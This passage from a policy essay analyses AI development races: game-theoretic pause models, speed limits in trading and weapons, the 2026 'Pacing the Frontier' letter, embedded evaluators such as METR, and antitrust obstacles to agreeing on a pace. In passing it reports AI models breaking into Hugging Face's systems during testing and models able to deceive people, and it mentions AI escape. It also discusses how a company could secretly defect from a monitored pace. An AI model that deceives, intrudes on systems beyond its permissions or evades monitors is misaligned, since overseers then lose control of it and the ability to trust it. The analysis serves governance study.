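This is still later than the firms would like. If they could make a binding agreement, they would stop when the hazard reached a − b, because a firm in a joint race gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's. In an example where a = 0.5, b = 0.25, and the hazard starts at 0.1 and grows at a rate of 0.4, firms with a binding agreement would stop after 2.3 units of time, having run a 31% risk of disaster. Without one, they stop after 4.0 units, when the risk has reached 63%. Perfect information prevents an endless race here, but the firms still run about twice the risk they would accept under a binding agreement. Fudenberg and Koh compare them to a firm that always wrongly believes its rival is about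 to stop.

Suppose news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Until its rival hears the news, a firm that stops first loses ground and the danger continues. If the news is slow enough, racing forever becomes stable, although the firms could still manage to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, the hazard is constant at 1, a and b are as above, and the discount rate is 0.1. An endless race is then stable only if the average delay exceeds 15 units of time.

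That is far more lenient than the 0.61 in the other paper, and the difference comes mostly from the assumption that stopping ends the danger completely. Safety for both firms is worth 10 times current profit in this example, while an endless race is worth only 1.2 times. Even a small chance that the rival will hear the news quickly and stop is therefore worth a lot. A review limit wouldn't offer a prize like that, since work continues under it and each firm could speed up again. (The example also breaks one of the paper's stated assumptions, that the discount rate is higher than a − b, though all the values remain finite.)

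With faster news, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second. A firm that waits to hear that its rival has stopped before stopping itself gets a slightly more advanced product, so both may keep going for a while. Fudenberg and Koh show that once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay in the news.

Real pauses are easier to reverse than those in the model. According to the paper, the threat to restart could help firms stop earlier than they do in the model, but it could also support races that continue past the point where λ = a.

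### Trust, and why faster detection can hurt

A firm might also worry that its rival will never stop racing. Fudenberg and Koh add this worry to the example by supposing that each firm is either rational or bound to race forever, and that neither knows which the other is. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Rational firms can stop in two ways. Both can stop at an agreed time, each trusting that the other has done so, or one can stop first and hope that the other will follow when it finds out. The table shows how much trust each way requires, calculated from the paper's formulas.

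| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

With a lag of 4, the outcome depends on the level of trust. Below 6.9%, both firms race until a disaster happens. From 6.9% to 30.1%, they may both stop at once, or they may race forever because neither wants to stop first. Above 30.1%, two rational firms become less likely to race forever as trust grows, since each would rather stop first than face a rival that almost certainly won't.

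The percentages are low because safety is worth so much in this example, so how they change is more informative than their size. Fudenberg and Koh discuss a case close to that of a firm with 8.3% trust in its rival. With a lag of 4, such a firm can stop at the same time as its rival. With a lag of 2 or 1, its trust is too low for it to stop either first or at the same time, and both firms race to disaster. When the lag falls to 0.5, it becomes willing to stop first.

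Faster detection does harm in the middle of this range because it makes waiting less risky. When detection is slow, a firm that keeps racing until it can confirm that its rival has stopped runs a large risk of disaster in the meantime, so it is better off stopping on trust. When detection is faster, each firm waits for the other to stop, and neither does. Only when detection is very fast can a firm stop first without losing much before its rival responds.

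High trust largely removes the problem. With a lag of 0.5 and 50% trust, the probability that two rational firms both race forever is at most 0.7%. For firms that trust each other very little, a modest improvement in monitoring might do more harm than good unless something also made it safer to stop first, such as a fixed date on which an outsider confirmed that both had stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch what their rivals do over time and can respond to restraint by holding back themselves. These results seem to conflict with those of Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model more information about capabilities usually raised the risk, but that is a different kind of information. Although teams in that model may learn how capable their rivals are, each chooses its level of safety only once, so none can respond to a rival's caution. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial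 Intelligence* likewise compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public.

In practice, monitoring would probably reveal both whether a company is keeping to the limit and how far along it is. An examiner who confirms that a company is keeping to the limit may also show its rivals that it is two months behind, which could tempt it to gamble. Companies could reduce this risk by having examiners report only whether each company had kept to the limit.

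### More than two firms, and firms that differ

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have the same costs and prospects. When firms differ, a common pace lasts only if each prefers it to a race. Suppose one firm gains more from its own progress than the other, with a = 3 instead of 2. Its lower cutoff is 1, so at a hazard of 0.9 it would rather race, even though its rival would rather keep to the common pace. A company that urgently needs a better product to survive might be in the first firm's position.

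If firms can observe each other perfectly, the argument in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of them, because each firm that stops can count on the rest to follow. Gan (2026) is less optimistic about larger groups in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three AI companies that share the danger while competing for a commercial prize. Each company commits a fixed share of its computing power to capabilities research. Adding companies makes each one race harder, because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If one company slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

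When Gan's three companies race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Under the common rule that would suit the companies best, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1%.

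By Gan's formula for arrival dates, that rule would require each company to cut capabilities research from half of its computing power to less than 0.1%. The cut has to be this deep because computing power in the model doubles every six months, so halving the research share delays progress by six months at most. Companies might well agree that a common pace is in their joint interest and still refuse one this slow, especially since they earn money from customers along the way, which Gan leaves out.

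### When firms disagree about the danger

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, the firms know the hazard and agree on it, but people in AI do neither. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.3. The sceptical firm expects 0.435 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so it races. Once the firms are level, the worried firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the sceptical firm would keep advancing the frontier. Slowing down would only reduce the worried firm's profit, so it races too. It would do the same even if it believed the hazard was 1.2, well above the upper cutoff.

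A sceptic therefore has the same effect as a rival that never stops, even though it is acting rationally given its beliefs. This may be the most serious problem with relying on self-interest to hold a common pace. Better evidence about the danger could help. So could a law that made companies pay for smaller accidents, since a sceptic would then risk a loss that it believed could happen.

### Whether people can catch up during a pause

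Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety progress doesn't depend on what the firms do, but in practice companies can speed it up. Gan assumes that half of the normal growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety research. If a company raised that share from 5% to 20%, its safety knowledge would grow 1.5 times as fast. A similar improvement in review would raise g from 0.5 to 0.75 in the earlier example and lower the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5. At a hazard of 0.6, either racing or pacing could have lasted before, but now only pacing would.

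But people may need stronger AI to learn how to check stronger AI. If so, g would fall when the firms slowed down. In the extreme case, people would learn nothing during a pause, and firms above the threshold would wait forever.

It matters just as much what happens to the danger itself. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that it ends when both firms stop. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh let it continue at whatever level it has reached. A firm then can't escape the existing danger by stopping. It can only avoid adding to it, so it stops when

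a ≤ λ′/(r + λ),

where λ′ is how fast the hazard is rising. In the earlier example, with a = 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.1, the firms stopped when the hazard reached 0.5. If the danger persists, they never stop, because the right-hand side can't exceed 0.4, the rate at which the hazard grows. If the hazard grows twice as fast, they stop sooner than they otherwise would, at a hazard of about 0.17, because each further step adds a danger that they will have to live with permanently.

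In this version, a danger that is high but no longer growing doesn't restrain the firms at all. They expect to lose everything soon anyway, so a little more risk makes little difference to them. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

AI probably falls somewhere in between. Training a new model is risky because nobody yet knows what it can do. That risk ends when training stops, but the models already in use remain dangerous. In Gan's calibration, training and existing models each account for half of the total risk when companies race, and a year of safety research cuts a model's danger to about 36% of its earlier level. A pause that began with a hazard of 1% a month would then carry a total risk of about 11%, even if it lasted forever. If safety research stopped as well, the risk would reach 11% within the first year and keep rising.

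## Speed limits on decisions in trading and war

A review limit covers decisions as well as research, and in trading and war, machines have long made decisions faster than people can. Programs on stock exchanges buy and sell within millionths of a second, and computers on warships can fire at a missile before an officer has finished reading the warning. Regulators, exchanges and governments have tried to slow these machines down or keep people in charge of them. Some of those limits have lasted for decades among fierce competitors, though one lasted four days.

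### How traders profit from microseconds

Many financial products are nearly equivalent. For example, a fund in New York and a futures contract in Chicago both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, compared the prices of one such pair from 2005 to 2011. The prices were almost perfectly correlated over a minute but hardly correlated over a millisecond. Each time the price changed in one city, a fast trader could briefly buy at the old price in the other.

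Suppose a firm has offered to sell 1,000 shares of the fund at $500.01 when a price jump in Chicago makes them worth $500.06 each. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while its rivals send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if a rival's order arrives first, the rival gains $50 and the seller loses it. If the seller and five rivals are equally fast, the seller cancels in time in one race out of six and loses about $42 per race on average. It recovers the money by charging ordinary investors more, about 0.04 cents per share if it sells them 100,000 shares between jumps.

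A firm that became slightly faster than the other five would win nearly every race, so all six keep paying for speed. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a private $300 million cable, finished in 2010, that cut the round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish and colleagues found that the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit on each one stayed about the same. They estimated that this pair of products alone was worth about $75 million a year to the winners.

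These races are hard to count because ordinary market records don't show the losers. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) counted them using 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. Each of the exchange's hundred largest shares had about one race a minute, most often lasting 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

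The average race was worth only half a tick, the smallest amount by which a price can move. But there were so many races that together they acted like a tax of roughly 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the market's cost of liquidity (what investors pay to trade immediately) by 17%. If London is typical, the races are worth about $5 billion a year across stock markets worldwide.

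When several high-frequency trading firms race to react to the same public information, the public gains almost nothing from a price that is right five microseconds earlier. Romero notes that defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in. That may well be true of automated trading in general, but it is harder to believe of these races.

### Limits on trading speed

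Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges stop trading continuously and hold frequent auctions instead. An exchange would collect all the orders that arrived in an interval τ, such as a tenth of a second, and match them at a single price. A firm that was faster by δ would benefit only if news arrived in the last δ of the interval, which would happen a fraction

δ/τ

of the time. With a lead of 5 microseconds, that is one case in 20,000. In the other cases, the seller would have time to cancel, and rivals that wanted the shares would have to outbid each other.

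They took the idea to the US futures regulator, arguing that deeper markets would also have fewer sudden small crashes. US regulators have not required such auctions. A few exchanges offer them alongside continuous trading, so fast traders can keep racing. Exchanges also have little reason to end the races, because they sell the fast connections traders use to win them.

IEX, a trading venue that opened in 2013 and became a full US exchange in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fibre. The delay is the same for everyone, so it doesn't change who arrives first. It helps because IEX's own computers receive price changes from other exchanges without the delay, so they can update some customers' offers while a fast trader's order is still in the coil. Anyone who dislikes the delay can trade on another exchange, and IEX has usually handled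 only a few per cent of US share trading. NYSE American copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019.

IEX's survival is some evidence against the third premise of the competitive objection, that whoever accepts a limit alone loses ground that matters. Some big investors prefer a slower exchange, so IEX has had customers for more than a decade. But it has not slowed the rest of the market. Its 350-microsecond delay was also not meant to slow trading to human speed, since it is far shorter than the blink of an eye.

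Automatic trading halts are closer to a limit based on human review because they give people time to think. US exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 exposed a gap in this system. Prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, without falling far enough to trigger a market-wide halt. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules, but other exchanges kept trading the same shares. In Chicago, where one exchange handled all trading in the main futures contract, an automatic five-second pause came right before prices began to recover. Regulators soon introduced pauses for individual shares that applied on every exchange. The market-wide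 halt took effect four times in March 2020, and traders couldn't avoid it by sending orders to a different US exchange.

China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016, its exchanges introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market that day and again on 7 January, after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators suspended the rule that night. The two triggers were so close together that investors rushed to sell before the second one ended trading for the day. An AI company that knew a pause would begin at a certain level of capability might also rush to finish its riskiest experiments first.

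Taiwan came closest to using the auctions that economists had proposed. Its stock exchange had matched orders in periodic auctions for years, shortening the interval in steps until it reached five seconds in 2014. According to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*, it was the only major market to run such auctions throughout normal trading. The exchange's rule applied to everyone who traded there. But on 23 March 2020, after a decade of preparation, the exchange switched to continuous trading. *TAIFEX Offers Real-Time Market Data Ahead of Continuous Trading* (Abdel-Qader, 2019) gives the official reasons as efficiency and international standards.

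Whether investors gained is disputed. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) treats the switch as a natural experiment. According to The TRADE, a financial news site, it found smaller gaps between buying and selling prices, more stable prices and higher volumes. Citadel Securities is one of the world's largest high-speed trading firms, so it has an interest in that result. Academic research that used a comparison group found instead that trading cost more and traders displayed fewer shares for sale or purchase. The comparison group is a good reason to give the academic result more weight, especially as the switch came during the pandemic crash, when prices and volumes were abnormal.

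### Why militaries let machines fire

A sea-skimming missile appears over a warship's horizon about 28 km away. It reaches the ship in 93 seconds at 300 metres per second, or in 31 seconds at 900. The US Navy's last line of defence, a gun called Phalanx, is effective to about 1.5 km, a distance the faster missile covers in under two seconds. No crew could approve each shot in that time, so Phalanx can find, track and fire at a missile by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles struck the USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby.

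Relying on machines has also killed people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The computer had classified the British jet as a missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory board later found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. People were formally in charge, but they had little time and no good way to check the computer's output.

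US policy allows this danger for close defence. It exempts certain weapons from an extra senior review if people supervise them and they protect crewed ships or bases from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The exception is narrow because the targets are objects such as missiles, the area is small and the crew can switch the weapon off.

The pressure to decide faster is much weaker for nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections, but neither country gives up much by following it. Both have forces that could retaliate after an attack, so letting a machine decide to launch within seconds would add little to deterrence, and it could kill millions of people if the machine responded to a false alarm.

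The value of such control depends on whether the person has an independent reason to doubt the machine. In September 1983, Soviet computers reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. An officer who knew only what an AI had selected for display might have had no reason to doubt the alarm.

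### Human judgement in US weapons policy

Most military decisions fall between missile defence and nuclear war, and the American rule for them is loose. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that nobody has to control a weapon by hand, as long as people are involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

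Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving its ambiguities unresolved. Officials have defended the vagueness by saying that the right amount of human judgement varies with the situation. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* lists the time available to engage as one factor. If the amount does depend on time, the standard could require less human judgement as fighting gets faster. Limiting decisions to the speed of human review would instead require the fighting to slow down.

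Under the senior review, three top officials must approve a covered weapon before its formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need", but the Pentagon must now tell Congress about any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. The review has probably not delayed weapons much. As of 2019, seven years after the policy began, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through it, and Breaking Defense describes the policy's 2023 revision as adding no major new limits on development.

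Testing is probably the larger delay. If machine learning changes how a weapon works, the military has to test it again. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that testing can take longer than building the next version. If a supplier retrains a drone's software every two weeks and testing takes six, three newer versions will be waiting when one passes. The military then has to skip two of every three versions or use some without testing them. Wood and Hamilton would place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review runs alongside development. That should help to catch some problems earlier, but companies would choose whether to ask for advice, and advisers who help to shape a weapon may find it harder to reject.

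The US government has used the competitive objection to justify changing the rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June, says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI through "undue bureaucracy" while competitors used it with little regard for human oversight. It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. It also calls for rigorous testing and for AI systems that people can control, so it doesn't by itself remove human judgement.

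In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised concerns about how the new version of the directive would work in practice. He asked what would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive since then. It is going ahead with a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should start operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

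*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for moving faster. It says caution "is not a neutral posture" because Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from each engagement, but it says elsewhere that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has only come closest. Its argument about jamming is more persuasive. Most drones become useless when the enemy jams their radio link to an operator, so an army that requires human approval for each strike may lose the drone as well as time.

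AI already speeds up targeting, even where people approve the strikes. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, cites a report that the Pentagon's Project Maven software let 20 people do targeting work that once took 2,000. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign in Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military site. Human approval is a weak safeguard if the reviewer has no time to find such an error.

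In January 2026, Hegseth ordered AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Center for AI Safety reports that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and later reached an agreement with OpenAI that allows autonomous use. Congress could set a limit that the Pentagon can't avoid by changing suppliers. The Senate's defence bill would bar the military from using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, and from planning attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgement. NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't specify what that judgement would involve.

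### What makes a speed limit last

The success of a speed limit seems to depend on whether one body can bind everyone to it, whether others can see a breach, and whether the public loses much from slower decisions.

| Limit | One body binds everyone | Others can see a breach | Public loses much from delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halts | Yes | Yes | No | In use since the late 1980s |
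| IEX's delay | No | Yes | No | Survives on one small exchange |
| Taiwan's auctions | Yes, in Taiwan | Yes | Disputed | Ended in 2020 |
| Human control of nuclear launch | No | Hardly | No | No known breach by the US or China |
| Human judgement in other weapons | No | Hardly | Yes, in some battles | Under revision |

Compliance with a speed limit is much easier to check in trading than in war. An exchange records the time of every order, and a trader can't secretly skip the coil of fibre that delays orders. In war, a country could drop its limit overnight without its enemies knowing, because the same drone may or may not need a person's approval, depending on its settings and its crew's orders. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, though operators have used it with a person making the final decision. Analysts still disagree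 about whether a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, attacked without human control in Libya.

The loss from delay may matter most, because a limit has a better chance when those under it lose little by obeying. Taiwan's exchange could bind every trader and see every order, yet it gave up its auctions because it believed faster trading was better. The United States and China can't bind each other on nuclear launch or easily check what the other does, but each has good reasons of its own to keep a person in charge. Five cases can't prove a rule, and China's trading halt met the first two conditions but still failed because of its design.

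### Where AI research differs

This is also where the comparison with AI research is weakest. A race between traders decides who gets $50, and the public would lose almost nothing if all the traders were slowed equally. If AI research finds a treatment a year sooner, patients benefit whichever company finds it. AI companies also compete for the same customers and investors, and an equal slowdown would leave their ranking much the same, but the public would wait longer for the results. A review limit on AI research therefore has to prevent enough harm to justify that wait, and showing that the race is wasteful, as Budish and colleagues could for trading, isn't enough.

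AI research also has no equivalent of an exchange, a single place where a regulator can delay every trade, because the research happens inside separate companies. Trading halts respond to a price that everyone can see, while a dangerous change in an AI model may produce no public signal.

Breaking a speed limit would also matter more in AI research than in trading. Winning one race doesn't make a trader faster in the next, so a few minutes of cheating would bring only a few minutes of profit, whereas a secret lead in AI research can keep growing. Mistakes in trading are also easier to undo. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades that had been made at absurd prices, but no developer could reverse an AI's escape in the same way.

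## Whether companies can agree on a pace

AI research has no equivalent of a stock exchange, where one rule slows every trader, so companies would have to agree on a common pace or have a government set one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can sometimes keep to a pace without a contract, provided a disaster would harm them enough and each soon finds out if the other speeds up. During 2026, the leaders of four of the biggest AI companies spoke in favour of going more slowly, but by early December they had announced no agreement on a pace.

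### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control, and that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting a deliberate pace.

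The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said they didn't want a pause. They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party confirming that everyone else had slowed down too.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Two days later, Notebookcheck counted 1,293. In an early tally, Anthropic had the most signatories, with 546, or about 10% of the people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn. OpenAI had 350 (3%) and Google 199 (2%). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed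 the letter as companies. Mowshowitz notes that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing.

These people gave up little by signing the letter, and it bound nobody. In the models, one company that thinks the danger is small can make all the others race. The letter provided some evidence on this problem, because senior scientists at several rivals said publicly that they took the danger seriously. But they didn't say how large they thought it was, or what would make them want to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be lethal, complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from AI models escaping a test environment to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it attracted more signatories. The vagueness also means the signatories could still disagree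 about when to use the tools they asked for.

### What the companies' leaders endorsed

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a lot by studying them, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

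Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right", Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at lunchtime that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Hassabis said that the essay's direction was correct and that the details needed working through.

Only Anthropic committed to anything specific that day. Amodei set out three steps, and the company took the first on its own by promising embedded evaluators lasting access. The second step, in which companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, depends on the other companies and on the government. The third depends on other countries. In their public replies, Musk, Altman and Hassabis gave no speed, date or condition for slowing down. Altman had also said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public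 this year because it had too much safety work to do, but that business decision didn't limit research.

People can agree to slow AI progress and mean very different things by it. In Gan's model of three companies, the best common rule stretched 18 months of progress to 69 months, while a chief executive who supports pacing might have had 20 months in mind.

### What an embedded evaluator can see

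If the companies agreed on a pace, each would want to know that the others were keeping to it. Amodei's evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models.

The first team started in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that its members have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and that evaluators should hold no shares in a company they examine.

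A team of six can't follow everything that happens at Anthropic, which has roughly 30,000 AI agents, or 5,000 for each team member. How much this matters depends on the rule being checked. If the rule is that Anthropic must wait 14 days before using a new model for research, an evaluator needs to know when training ended and when researchers first used the model, and could find both dates in a few computer logs. A strict review limit is much harder to check, because the team could test people's understanding only by sampling, as in a comprehension audit.

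Evaluators could shorten the detection lag, which is the time it takes to notice a breach, confirm it and tell the other companies. Evaluators inside the company help most with noticing, which companies can be slow to do themselves. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A rival with no access to either company would have taken even longer to make that connection.

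Confirming a finding can take months. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. Suppose two companies had agreed to halve their pace, but one secretly continued at the current pace, with the length of tasks its models could handle doubling every four months. If its rival found out after 16 weeks, the defector's models could by then have handled tasks about 1.4 times as long as the rival's. However, METR was reviewing a complicated risk report, and an evaluator based at the company could probably confirm a breach of a simple waiting period within days.

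The last part of the lag depends on what the evaluators may publish. Anthropic can make METR remove non-public information, as it did in November. But METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That may be nearly enough to keep a common pace, since rivals mainly need to know whether a company is keeping to it.

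Critics doubt that METR would be free to give an unwelcome answer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank.

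These objections are stronger if evaluators are expected to enforce a limit than if they only report whether companies keep to it. METR can't stop Anthropic from breaking a limit, but if Anthropic removed METR's team, its rivals would hear about it and could draw their own conclusions. The social ties are more worrying, since an evaluator on friendly terms with the company might give it the benefit of the doubt and say nothing.

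METR's team at Anthropic also can't tell Anthropic how fast OpenAI or Google is going. To keep to a common pace, the companies would all need evaluators. Evaluators at one company may still help a little by giving rivals reason to believe it is being careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gained by being careful only if its rival believed it was.

### Why US law makes an agreement risky

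An agreement on pace could be illegal in the United States even if every company wanted it for good reasons. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", and courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to produce less.

Suppose four companies each sell 100 units at $10 that cost them $6 to make, so each earns $400. If all four cut their output to 80 and the price rises to $14, each earns $640, while customers get less and pay more. If only one company cuts its output, the price might rise to just $11, and it would still earn $400 while its rivals earned $500. The four therefore have to act together to gain from cutting output, and the law targets that kind of joint action. Courts treat a plain agreement to fix prices or restrict output as illegal in itself and don't consider arguments that it did some good. They judge less clear-cut agreements by weighing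 their effects on competition.

Companies that agree to develop AI more slowly are agreeing to give customers a worse product than they would otherwise have had. The US Justice Department has treated this kind of agreement as an antitrust offence before. In 1969, it sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting to a conspiracy.

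Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than it might seem. A society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that defendants can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making almost the same claim. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had raised.

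A company that loses such a case pays customers three times their losses. If 50 million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for a year, the damages would come to $3.6 billion, and a court could make any one of the companies pay the whole sum. Executives who fix prices or output can also go to prison.

The wording of an agreement could therefore matter a lot. A cap of one doubling every six months looks like a restriction on output, while a ban on using a new model for research until outside experts have examined it looks more like a safety standard, which courts usually judge by its effects. A review limit falls somewhere between the two, since it sets no speed but everyone involved knows it will slow research.

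Without an agreement, a company may still slow down on its own, even if it expects the others to follow. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep to a common pace in a similar way, with each watching the other and responding. Companies may also lobby the government together for a law that binds them all, and once it exists they can obey it without agreeing on anything. Talks between rivals about training schedules are riskier, because a court could treat them as evidence of a secret deal.

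### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver from the government to coordinate on pace, and he asked for a narrow one covering safety talks. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver. The two positions are compatible, since a company needs no waiver to improve its own safety but might need one to agree with competitors on speed.

Six days after the essay, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California and asked to represent other subscribers. They argue that the companies' leaders had agreed to slow AI development and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built the complaint from public statements, including Amodei's remark about the waiver and Altman's reply. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic,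 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

The case looks weak on the public evidence. In 2007, the Supreme Court ruled that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough to support such a claim unless something suggests they agreed on it. Three executives praising a rival's essay on the day it came out is suggestive, but the proposal they praised depends partly on the government, and none of them announced a change in his company's research. The subscribers would also have to show they lost something, and OpenAI released several new models that month. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims by early December. Even so, the case gives lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing pace with each other at all.

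Whether the companies need a waiver is disputed. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing, and explores how policy could allow it. Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

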